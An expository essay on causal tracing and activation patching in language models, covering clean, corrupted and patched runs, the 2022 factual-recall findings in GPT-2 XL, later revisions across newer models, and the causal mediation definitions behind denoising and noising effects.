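# Causal tracing in language models: what it shows, what it misses, and whether it is a theory of interpretability

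## What does causal tracing try to find out?

Causal tracing is a method for finding out which internal states of a language model matter for a given answer. The experimenter damages the model's input until the model no longer gives the answer, restores one internal state to its original value, and measures how much of the answer's probability recovers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model carries facts such as the location of a landmark. It is a form of activation patching, a family of experiments that overwrite part of a network's internal state during a computation and record the effect on the output.

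Causal tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Engineers know little about those computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone who has the model can print every number in it, but nobody wrote down the procedure that those numbers carry out. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the original causal tracing experiments, has 1.5 billion learned parameters and is small by current standards.

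### How a prompt becomes an answer

Meng and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a GPT model should continue with "Seattle". The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which applies causal tracing to a similar prompt, shows the subject as four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le".

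For every token in the vocabulary the model has a learned vector (a list of numbers), the token's embedding. The model takes the embedding of each token in the prompt and adds a second vector that marks its position. That leaves one vector per position, and from then on each layer of the network adds something to these vectors. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the update is

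$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

The two added terms are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and of its MLP at that position. Unrolled back to the start, the equation makes the vector at any layer equal to the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative, but no layer wipes the vector and starts again. (The equation hides a normalisation step, which rescales the vectors before each part of the network uses them. Barez and colleagues treat it, for a fixed input, as roughly a change of scale, so the additive picture mostly survives.)

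Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. In GPT models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model answers the Space Needle prompt at the last position, over "downtown", and information about the Space Needle can reach that position only through attention.

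The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original length. Barez and colleagues describe the usual view that attention routes information while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts. The claim that MLPs retrieve facts rests partly on causal tracing, so it can't independently support the method. Newer models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use modified versions of both attention and the MLP.

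After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit $z$ and divides by the total:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" after a Space Needle prompt that ends in "is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens lowers the probability to 0.001. So the answer depends on the name of the building, as expected. Causal tracing tries to find out which of the many vectors between the name and the answer carry that dependence.

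An activation is a vector that the network computes at some layer and position while it processes an input. A component is a part of the network whose output an experimenter can replace, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or the whole hidden state $h$.

### Information that is present but unused

Suppose a researcher suspects that the activation over "le" already contains information about the city. The researcher could run the model on the names of many landmarks, save the activations at that point, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the city from them. If the probe does well on landmarks that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the city.

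Activations might contain information about a property without the model ever using it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the technique, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to the experiment's design. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the probe's accuracy depends only on the activation, not on what later layers do with it. The activation can contain information left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with the property, or a flexible probe may have memorised its training examples. In one study Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations.

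*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures, in one case, how much the information a probe can find in a model overlaps with the information the model uses. The researchers asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive, and took an existing probe for truthfulness. They broke the model's activations into 16,384 possible features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top hundred of each ranking had only 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending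 on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

This is one probe on one model, and 6 per cent is still well above chance, so the probe was not entirely wrong. But most of what it relied on did not drive the answer. The gap between what can be read from a model and what drives its answers also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that simple linear methods can recover relations between concepts from all four models it tests, but the directions they identify have much less control over the predictions of Qwen3 14B than over those of two Llama models.

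An intervention gets at use directly. The experimenter changes the activation, lets the rest of the computation run as normal, and looks at the output. If the output changes, something downstream depended on what was there. An early version of the idea, amnesic probing, starts from a probe with direction $w$ and deletes the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

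Early interventions of this kind gave mixed results. Belinkov describes a 2018 study in which using a probe to adjust activations improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, which is evidence that the model used the information the probe had found. The amnesic probing study of 2021 found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's performance even when the property was easy to read out. I think these results are a reason to intervene case by case, since probe accuracy would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

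Barez and colleagues note that an intervention that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or have another route to the same answer. A change in the output is therefore much better evidence that the information was used than no change is that it was unused.

### The network as a causal graph

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave these experiments a framework from the statistics of cause and effect. In their example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. To find out how much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, a statistician draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and treats the aspirin as a mediator, a variable on the path between the drug and the disease. Vig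 and colleagues studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output.

Measuring a drug's effect on a patient is hard because the causal graph is partly guesswork and nobody can observe the same patient both with the drug and without it. Neither problem arises with a network. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's computation graph is by definition its full causal graph. An experimenter can also run the same sentence through the model any number of times and hold any node at any value, a degree of control that very few sciences have. The causal literature writes holding a node Z at a value z as do(Z = z), which means that someone sets Z from outside, whatever value its usual causes would have given it.

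The full graph doesn't explain a network's behaviour, because it only reproduces the network with every operation in it. Mueller and colleagues remark that treating the whole graph as a single mediator would trivially explain everything. To get a useful explanation, researchers have to choose units (neurons, heads, layers, directions in a vector) and find a small set of them that accounts for a behaviour. The value they set a node to also matters, because a value that the network never produces by itself may put later layers into a state from which we can learn little about normal operation.

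### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching takes its replacement values from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic version as three passes:

- In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations.
- In the corrupted run, the model processes a damaged or altered prompt and no longer gives the original answer.
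- In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the patched run, the restored activation carried information that the corruption had destroyed, and the later layers could use it. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where restoring an activation makes "Seattle" more likely.

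The copying can also go in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "denoising" for copying a clean activation into a corrupted run and "noising" for the reverse. Denoising tests which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests which ones break it when corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

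A causal tracing result depends on how the two prompts differ. An activation in "The Colosseum is in" reflects the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, whereas patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where it handles the language and may not affect its recall of the fact. Zeroing the activation would mix the effects of all three.

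A second example needs no stored fact. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 small performs it. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a natural corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John".

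Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent, because it also assigned probability to the rest of its vocabulary.

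### Four overlapping names

Researchers use the names for this technique inconsistently. Zhang and Nanda list activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as names for one technique. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly do the same, but note that some people use "causal tracing" for the noise-based experiment of Meng and colleagues and others use it for any clean-to-corrupted patching. They recommend avoiding the name. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, while noting that other researchers use "patching" to include ablation (replacing an activation with zeros or an average) and arbitrary transformations.

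There is some history behind the muddle. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sorts the work into two strands. Interchange interventions come from research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network matches a simpler causal model. Patching and causal tracing come from the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues. The operation on the network is often identical, and the difference lies in what the experimenter wants to conclude from it. That seems worth preserving in the vocabulary, so the terms have these meanings from here on:

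| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Activation patching | The whole family: overwriting an activation in one run with its value from another run |
| Causal tracing | The 2022 form: noise on the subject's embeddings, then restoring clean states |
| Interchange intervention | Patching between two ordinary inputs, to test whether an activation plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm |
| Causal mediation analysis | The statistical framework that splits an effect into the part that passes through a chosen mediator and the part that does not |

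These methods raise two questions that are easily confused. One, about evidence, is what an experimenter has established when restoring one activation brings "Seattle" back, and whether the finding would hold with a different corruption, score or set of prompts. The other, about theory, is whether such findings, or the causal framework behind them, amount to a theory of what it means to interpret a network, or could at least support a theory of how networks work. A good answer to one does not settle the other. Mueller and colleagues say explicitly that finding influential components is not yet mechanistic understanding, and they complain that most studies in the field share no theoretical foundations. Even if a trace identified with perfect reliability which activation matters, it could leave open what that activation represents or why the network computes it.

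## How is a causal trace run, and what did it find about factual recall?

A causal trace runs one prompt through one model hundreds of times and restores a different internal state each time. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", Meng and colleagues follow these steps:

1. In the clean run, save the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ at every position $i$ and layer $l$, and record the probability of "Seattle".
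2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Record the new probability of "Seattle".
3. In the patched run, keep the same noisy embeddings, restore the clean hidden state at one position and layer, and record the probability again.
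4. Repeat step 3 for every other position and layer.

They do this with ten samples of noise for each prompt. The Space Needle prompt has seven tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the map has 336 cells.

The restored state doesn't stay clean. At the next layer, attention can mix in information from the other subject tokens, which are still noisy. Later positions can read the restored state, but only from that layer on, because the earlier layers have already run. So restoring a state brings the answer back only if the state contains something the model can still use at that depth.

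Two differences in probability summarise the result. If $o$ is the correct answer, $P$ its probability in the clean run and $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, then

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one clean state raises that probability again.

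Arora (2023) replicates this example in the notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)* and gets a probability of 0.976 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.026 in the corrupted run. The total effect is therefore 0.950. Suppose that restoring the state over "le" at layer 15 raised the probability to 0.600 (a made-up number). The indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.026 = 0.574, or about 60 per cent of the total effect, and 0.574 would go into that cell of the map.

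In the notebook's corrupted run, the model's top guesses become "Los", "San", "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Chicago", all cities or the beginnings of city names. The words "is in downtown" carry no noise, so the model still predicts a city but has lost information about which one. The trace therefore shows how the model uses the subject's identity, and it may miss states that matter for other parts of the task.

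### From one fact to a thousand

Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They took these from CounterFact, a dataset they had built from simple statements about people, places and products. The model was less sure of most of these facts than of the Space Needle's location. It gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, and the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects were:

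| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | About 8 points |

The effects cluster at two sites. The late site, in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, is almost inevitable because the model computes its answer from the final-layer vector at that position. Restoring that vector always restores the clean probability exactly.

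The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring a single vector there, about a third of the way through the network, recovers nearly half of the total effect. It makes some sense that the last subject token matters most, since it is the only subject position that can draw on the whole name.

The MLP and attention rows come from a slightly different experiment. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten adjacent layers at a time and plotted the result at the centre of the window. As a result, the 8.7 points for hidden states and the 6.6 points for MLPs are not directly comparable. A hidden state contains everything the model has accumulated at that position, whereas ten restored MLP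 outputs are added to a stream that still contains the noisy embedding.

Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. GPT-2 XL relies on the state over "Windows" to name the maker of "Windows Media Player", and hardly at all on the end of the name. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive word is "Mitsubishi". The decisive layer also varies. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* finds that many facts have their strongest MLP effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the average peak.

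Meng and colleagues found both sites again in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. In both models, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token stood out more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers may have to gather the pieces of a name within a layer or two. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a clean state at the earlier subject tokens made the right answer less likely.

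### Present at a layer, or computed there?

The peak at layer 15 shows that the hidden state there contains information GPT-2 XL can use to recall the fact. It doesn't show that layer 15 computed that information, let alone that the layer's weights store it. A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring it restores the embedding and every attention and MLP contribution up to that layer. If an MLP at layer 4 had already produced everything the model needs to answer "Seattle", and layers 5 to 15 had added nothing relevant, restoring the state at layer 15 would still bring "Seattle" back.

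The rise in the effect over the early layers is also ambiguous. Restoring the embedding of "le" should do little, because the last fragment of a name does not identify a building. A few layers later, attention has brought in "Space" and "Need", and the same position holds something much closer to the full name. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model assembling the name before it recalls the city.

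A large effect also does not show what information the restored vector contains. It could contain "Seattle" in some form, or a good representation of the Space Needle from which later layers work out the city, and the answer would return in both cases. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these two roles content and routing, and try to separate them in *From Parameters to Answers*.

Researchers asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They took the difference between the model's state at the end of the question and its state for a country on another continent, such as China. They then removed the part of this difference that lined up with differences between continents, which they had estimated from six other prompts with known answers. The remaining direction mainly marked which country the question was about. When they reversed the model's state along this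 direction, the answer changed, and so did the information about continents that formed in later layers. The altered state had apparently caused the later layers to retrieve a different fact.

So a state can have a large effect on the answer without yet containing it. The two roles may not separate cleanly, though. The estimate of what "continent information" looks like is based on only six countries, and in a related experiment with two countries in each prompt, Wei and colleagues found no sustained range of layers in Llama where routing had this kind of effect.

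### Cutting the MLPs out of the path

Meng and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to testing where the computation happens. They again restored a clean state at a subject token in the corrupted run, but they also froze the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the ordinary corrupted run. The clean state could still influence the answer through attention, but the MLPs above it could no longer respond to it.

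With the MLPs frozen, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers instead did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that the middle-layer MLPs still have to process the subject information in an early state, while a later state already contains the result.

This is better evidence about computation than the basic trace, because it compares the same restored state with and without a particular kind of later processing. But a frozen MLP still adds the vector it computed for the noisy name, which may work against the clean state, so some of the lost effect could come from that interference. Even if none of it does, the experiment shows only that the MLPs do something necessary with the name. They could be recalling the city, or they could be turning the name into a form that other parts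 of the model use to recall it.

Meng and colleagues based their localized factual association hypothesis on the two experiments. They proposed that the model recalls facts about a subject in its middle-layer MLPs, at the last subject token. Under this hypothesis, each of these MLPs receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of the subject that the model memorised in training. The outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

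They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers hardly matters, so the model could store a given fact equally well in the MLP of any middle layer. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP with an editing method called ROME. Using edits as a test raises separate problems about what a successful edit proves.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

Later studies have mostly confirmed that something important happens at the last subject token in the early or middle layers, but they have revised much of the rest of the original account.

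One problem is that a right answer need not involve recall at all. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four groups:

- exact recall, where the model consistently gives the correct answer about a well-known subject and no obvious shortcut is available;
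- heuristics, where the model gives a consistent answer about an invented person, so it can't have memorised anything;
- guesswork, where the model's answer is of the right type but does not hold up when the wording changes;
- generic text, where the continuation is not a fact.

In causal traces on 1,000 examples each of exact recall, heuristics, guesses and generic text, only exact recall produced the clear MLP peak in the middle layers at the last subject token. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the last position mattered most. For heuristics, no position stood out.

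This supports the 2022 hypothesis, since the peak appears where the hypothesis predicts it and is missing where the model has nothing to recall. But Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of the three factual groups and roughly reproduced the original result, even though two thirds of the mixture was not exact recall. An average over correct answers can therefore show the pattern expected of recall when only a minority of the answers come from recall. Of the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, they judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

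They don't claim that this explains the 2022 results. They found that the traces change with the probability of the answer, and the groups also differ in how confident the model is, so confidence may account for some of the contrast between groups.

### Does attention only copy?

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the same kind of prompt in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they blocked attention connections, whereas Meng and colleagues had restored states. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a window of adjacent layers (nine in GPT-2 XL). In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. They explicitly distinguish their method, which tests where information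 moves, from causal tracing, which tests where it is.

They then looked at what the last subject token contains. They converted its hidden state into scores for the whole vocabulary, as the model does with its final state, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced it by about 88 per cent, against less than 30 per cent for attention. (Reading middle layers through the output vocabulary is only an approximation, and a poor one in the earliest layers.)

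This supports the claim that MLPs build up knowledge about the subject, though it puts more weight on early MLPs than Meng and colleagues did. Their account of attention needs more revision. For 68 per cent of prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last position whose top token was the model's eventual answer. In the subject's hidden state just before, that token ranked around 1,000th on average. Attention evidently selects the right attribute, because copying the subject's state across would have left it ranked below hundreds of others.

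Some attention heads may store facts as well. Geva and colleagues examined the heads' weights and found that, for 30 per cent of these events in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head mapped a subject token directly to the answer. So it is too simple to say that MLPs store facts and attention only moves information, even for the two models on which the early evidence rests.

### Newer models

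Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the traces on 17 models. Most of the GPT and Llama models had the familiar MLP peak. The Qwen models, and the DeepSeek models made by further training Qwen, also had strong effects from attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The DeepSeek models built on Llama did not, so the pattern seems to come from the base model.

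The severing test gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers that had looked most important reduced the indirect effect by only 8 per cent, while severing the corresponding MLPs reduced it by 84 per cent. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 31 and 70 per cent. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing doesn't suppress attention properly, because information can take other routes, so they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers instead. By that measure, early attention was important in most Qwen models, and they inferred that these models keep much of their factual knowledge there.

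That inference seems too strong. Early attention brings the first parts of a name to its last token. Restoring clean attention outputs at "le" would bring back clean information about "Space" and "Need", and zeroing them would remove it. Both interventions could have large effects even if attention only assembled the name and the MLPs alone recalled the fact. Severing attention might then do little because the restored state already contained the assembled name. The experiments show that early attention matters in Qwen, but not whether it stores facts.

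Other methods and models give similar results. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. It found an early site at the subject and a late site at the end of the prompt in every language model it covered. Both attention and MLPs had an effect at the early site. When the subject was an image instead of a name, three LLaVA models, which combine a language model with image input, had only the late site, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both.

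Masked diffusion language models are a harder test because they fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each position can attend to words on both sides. In a GPT model, the last subject token is special because it is the first position that can see the whole name, but in a diffusion model every position can. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, alongside Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four had the early MLP site at the last subject token. The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. Qwen again had some extra early attention, as did Dream, whose developers started from Qwen's weights.

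The early site is thus not a by-product of left-to-right attention, though a diffusion model may keep different information there than a GPT model does. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) looked more closely at LLaDA, replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. They found that attention in the first layer carries the wording of the relation (such as "is in downtown") into the subject's position, so the MLPs above it work on a mixture of subject and relation. This can't happen in a GPT model when the relation comes after the subject, because the subject tokens can't attend to it.

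### Many layers and more than one route

The claim that recall belongs to particular layers has held up least well. Guo and colleagues measured effects as a fraction of the total, so that 1 means full recovery. When they restored one layer at a time, no MLP in the two regions they examined contributed more than about 0.03. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 together recovered 0.78, and adding the first layer's attention brought this to 0.94. Eight separate contributions of 0.03 would total only 0.24, so the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the individual effects. A trace with ten-layer windows also produced a second peak around layers 18 to 25, but this came from many small contributions adding up, not from another place where the model retrieves the fact.

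Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers the subject has to pass through before the model can answer. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first found the earliest layer after which the state over the subject needed no further processing. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they copied the state over "Angela Merkel" at a given layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer that worked was, on average, 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

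They then searched for a minimal set of layers leading up to that point. The state over Merkel's name passed only through the layers in the set. At the layers in between, they substituted the states the model computes for another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The minimal sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the sets in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer in the middle.

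When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different set that also worked for about 80 per cent of facts in each model. These alternatives were longer and ended much later. It is unclear whether the models normally use the alternatives or whether the alternatives work only when an experimenter forces the computation through them. The search took the longest possible jump at each step, so it probably missed other routes.

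They call the view that models store facts in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". That is a fair criticism of how people often summarise the 2022 paper. But Meng and colleagues themselves described MLP outputs as accumulating over a range of layers, and found that restoring a single MLP had almost no effect. Their further conjecture, that any one middle-layer MLP could store a given fact, is harder to reconcile with the newer results, because the arrangement of layers matters if most facts need several of them in a particular order. And if the model can recall the same fact by a second route, a component can supply the answer in one experiment and be unnecessary in another.

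## What quantity does a causal trace measure?

Two experiments can give different results for the same component and both be correct, because there is more than one way to define how much a component matters, even in a very simple system. These definitions come from causal mediation analysis.

### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which can also make the drug work better or worse. The total effect of the drug is the difference in outcomes between patients on the drug and patients off it when everyone takes as much aspirin as they like. For a direct effect, the researcher can hold everyone's aspirin at a fixed dose and vary only the drug.

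The same method can't isolate the indirect effect, because no dose of aspirin stops the drug from acting on the disease directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had been on the drug. Any change in their health must then come from the aspirin.

In symbols, let $a$ stand for taking the drug and $a'$ for not taking it. $M(a)$ is the patient's aspirin intake on the drug, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the outcome without the drug but with that intake. $Y(a)$ is short for $Y(a, M(a))$, where nobody interferes with the aspirin. Then

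$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the aspirin intake is whatever the patient would have chosen, not a dose the researcher prescribes. In a network, one patched run is enough to compute $Y(a', M(a))$.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not always in a nonlinear one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, but its natural direct effect is zero because it does nothing without the extra aspirin. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a more extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then treat the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein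 works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to GPT-2, replacing the drug with a change to the prompt and the aspirin with a component of the network. Given "The nurse said that", the model tends to continue with "she". They measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. In their example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6.

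"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measures a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it has for "man". It measures the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" and holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". The prompts combine 17 templates with 169 professions, which gives 2,873 examples.

To study attention heads, they used sentences from two existing test sets, Winobias and Winogender. One begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A sensible continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. Here they changed "she" to "he" in the prompt, and the mediator was a head's attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. For most of the analysis they dropped sentences where this change had a weak or reversed effect, which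 left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small.

The effects were sparse. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on Winobias as intervening on all of them, and about 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of all neurons on the professions prompts. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect, so a small set can match the whole network partly because the effects of the rest roughly cancel one another out.

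The effects of attention heads were also close to additive, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so nonlinear. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, depending on the model. Direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. The effects of neurons were far from additive. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3.

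Vig and colleagues interpret the neuron result as synergy, but some of it may come from the choice of scale. A ratio of probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Two neurons that each independently multiply the ratio by 10 have separate effects of 9 and a joint effect of 99. On Winobias the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25, and for changes that small, multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. The difference between the head and neuron results is therefore partly due to the size of the effects.

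### Denoising and noising on two simple gates

For a language model, let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, $M$ the activation of the chosen component, and $Y$ the score for the output. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) and copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) then measure

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

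Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two made-up circuits, in which components A and B feed into an output. In the AND circuit the output is 1 only if both A and B are 1. In the OR circuit it is 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose that A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and that the experimenter patches A:

| | AND | OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
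| Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Noising effect | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In the AND circuit, a clean A is necessary to maintain the output but not sufficient to restore it, because B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, a clean A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can produce the output by itself. A researcher who only denoises will miss A in the AND circuit, and one who only noises will miss it in the OR circuit. In real models, a head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves roughly like part of an AND, and a head with a backup behaves roughly like part of an OR.

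Researchers still use "necessary" and "sufficient" as labels for the two experiments. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score how good a response is, uses "necessity" for noising and "sufficiency" for denoising, and noises by default. These labels leave out a condition. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient while everything else that the corruption changed stays corrupted, so the result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt had left B at 1, denoising A would have restored the output of the same AND circuit, and A would have looked sufficient.

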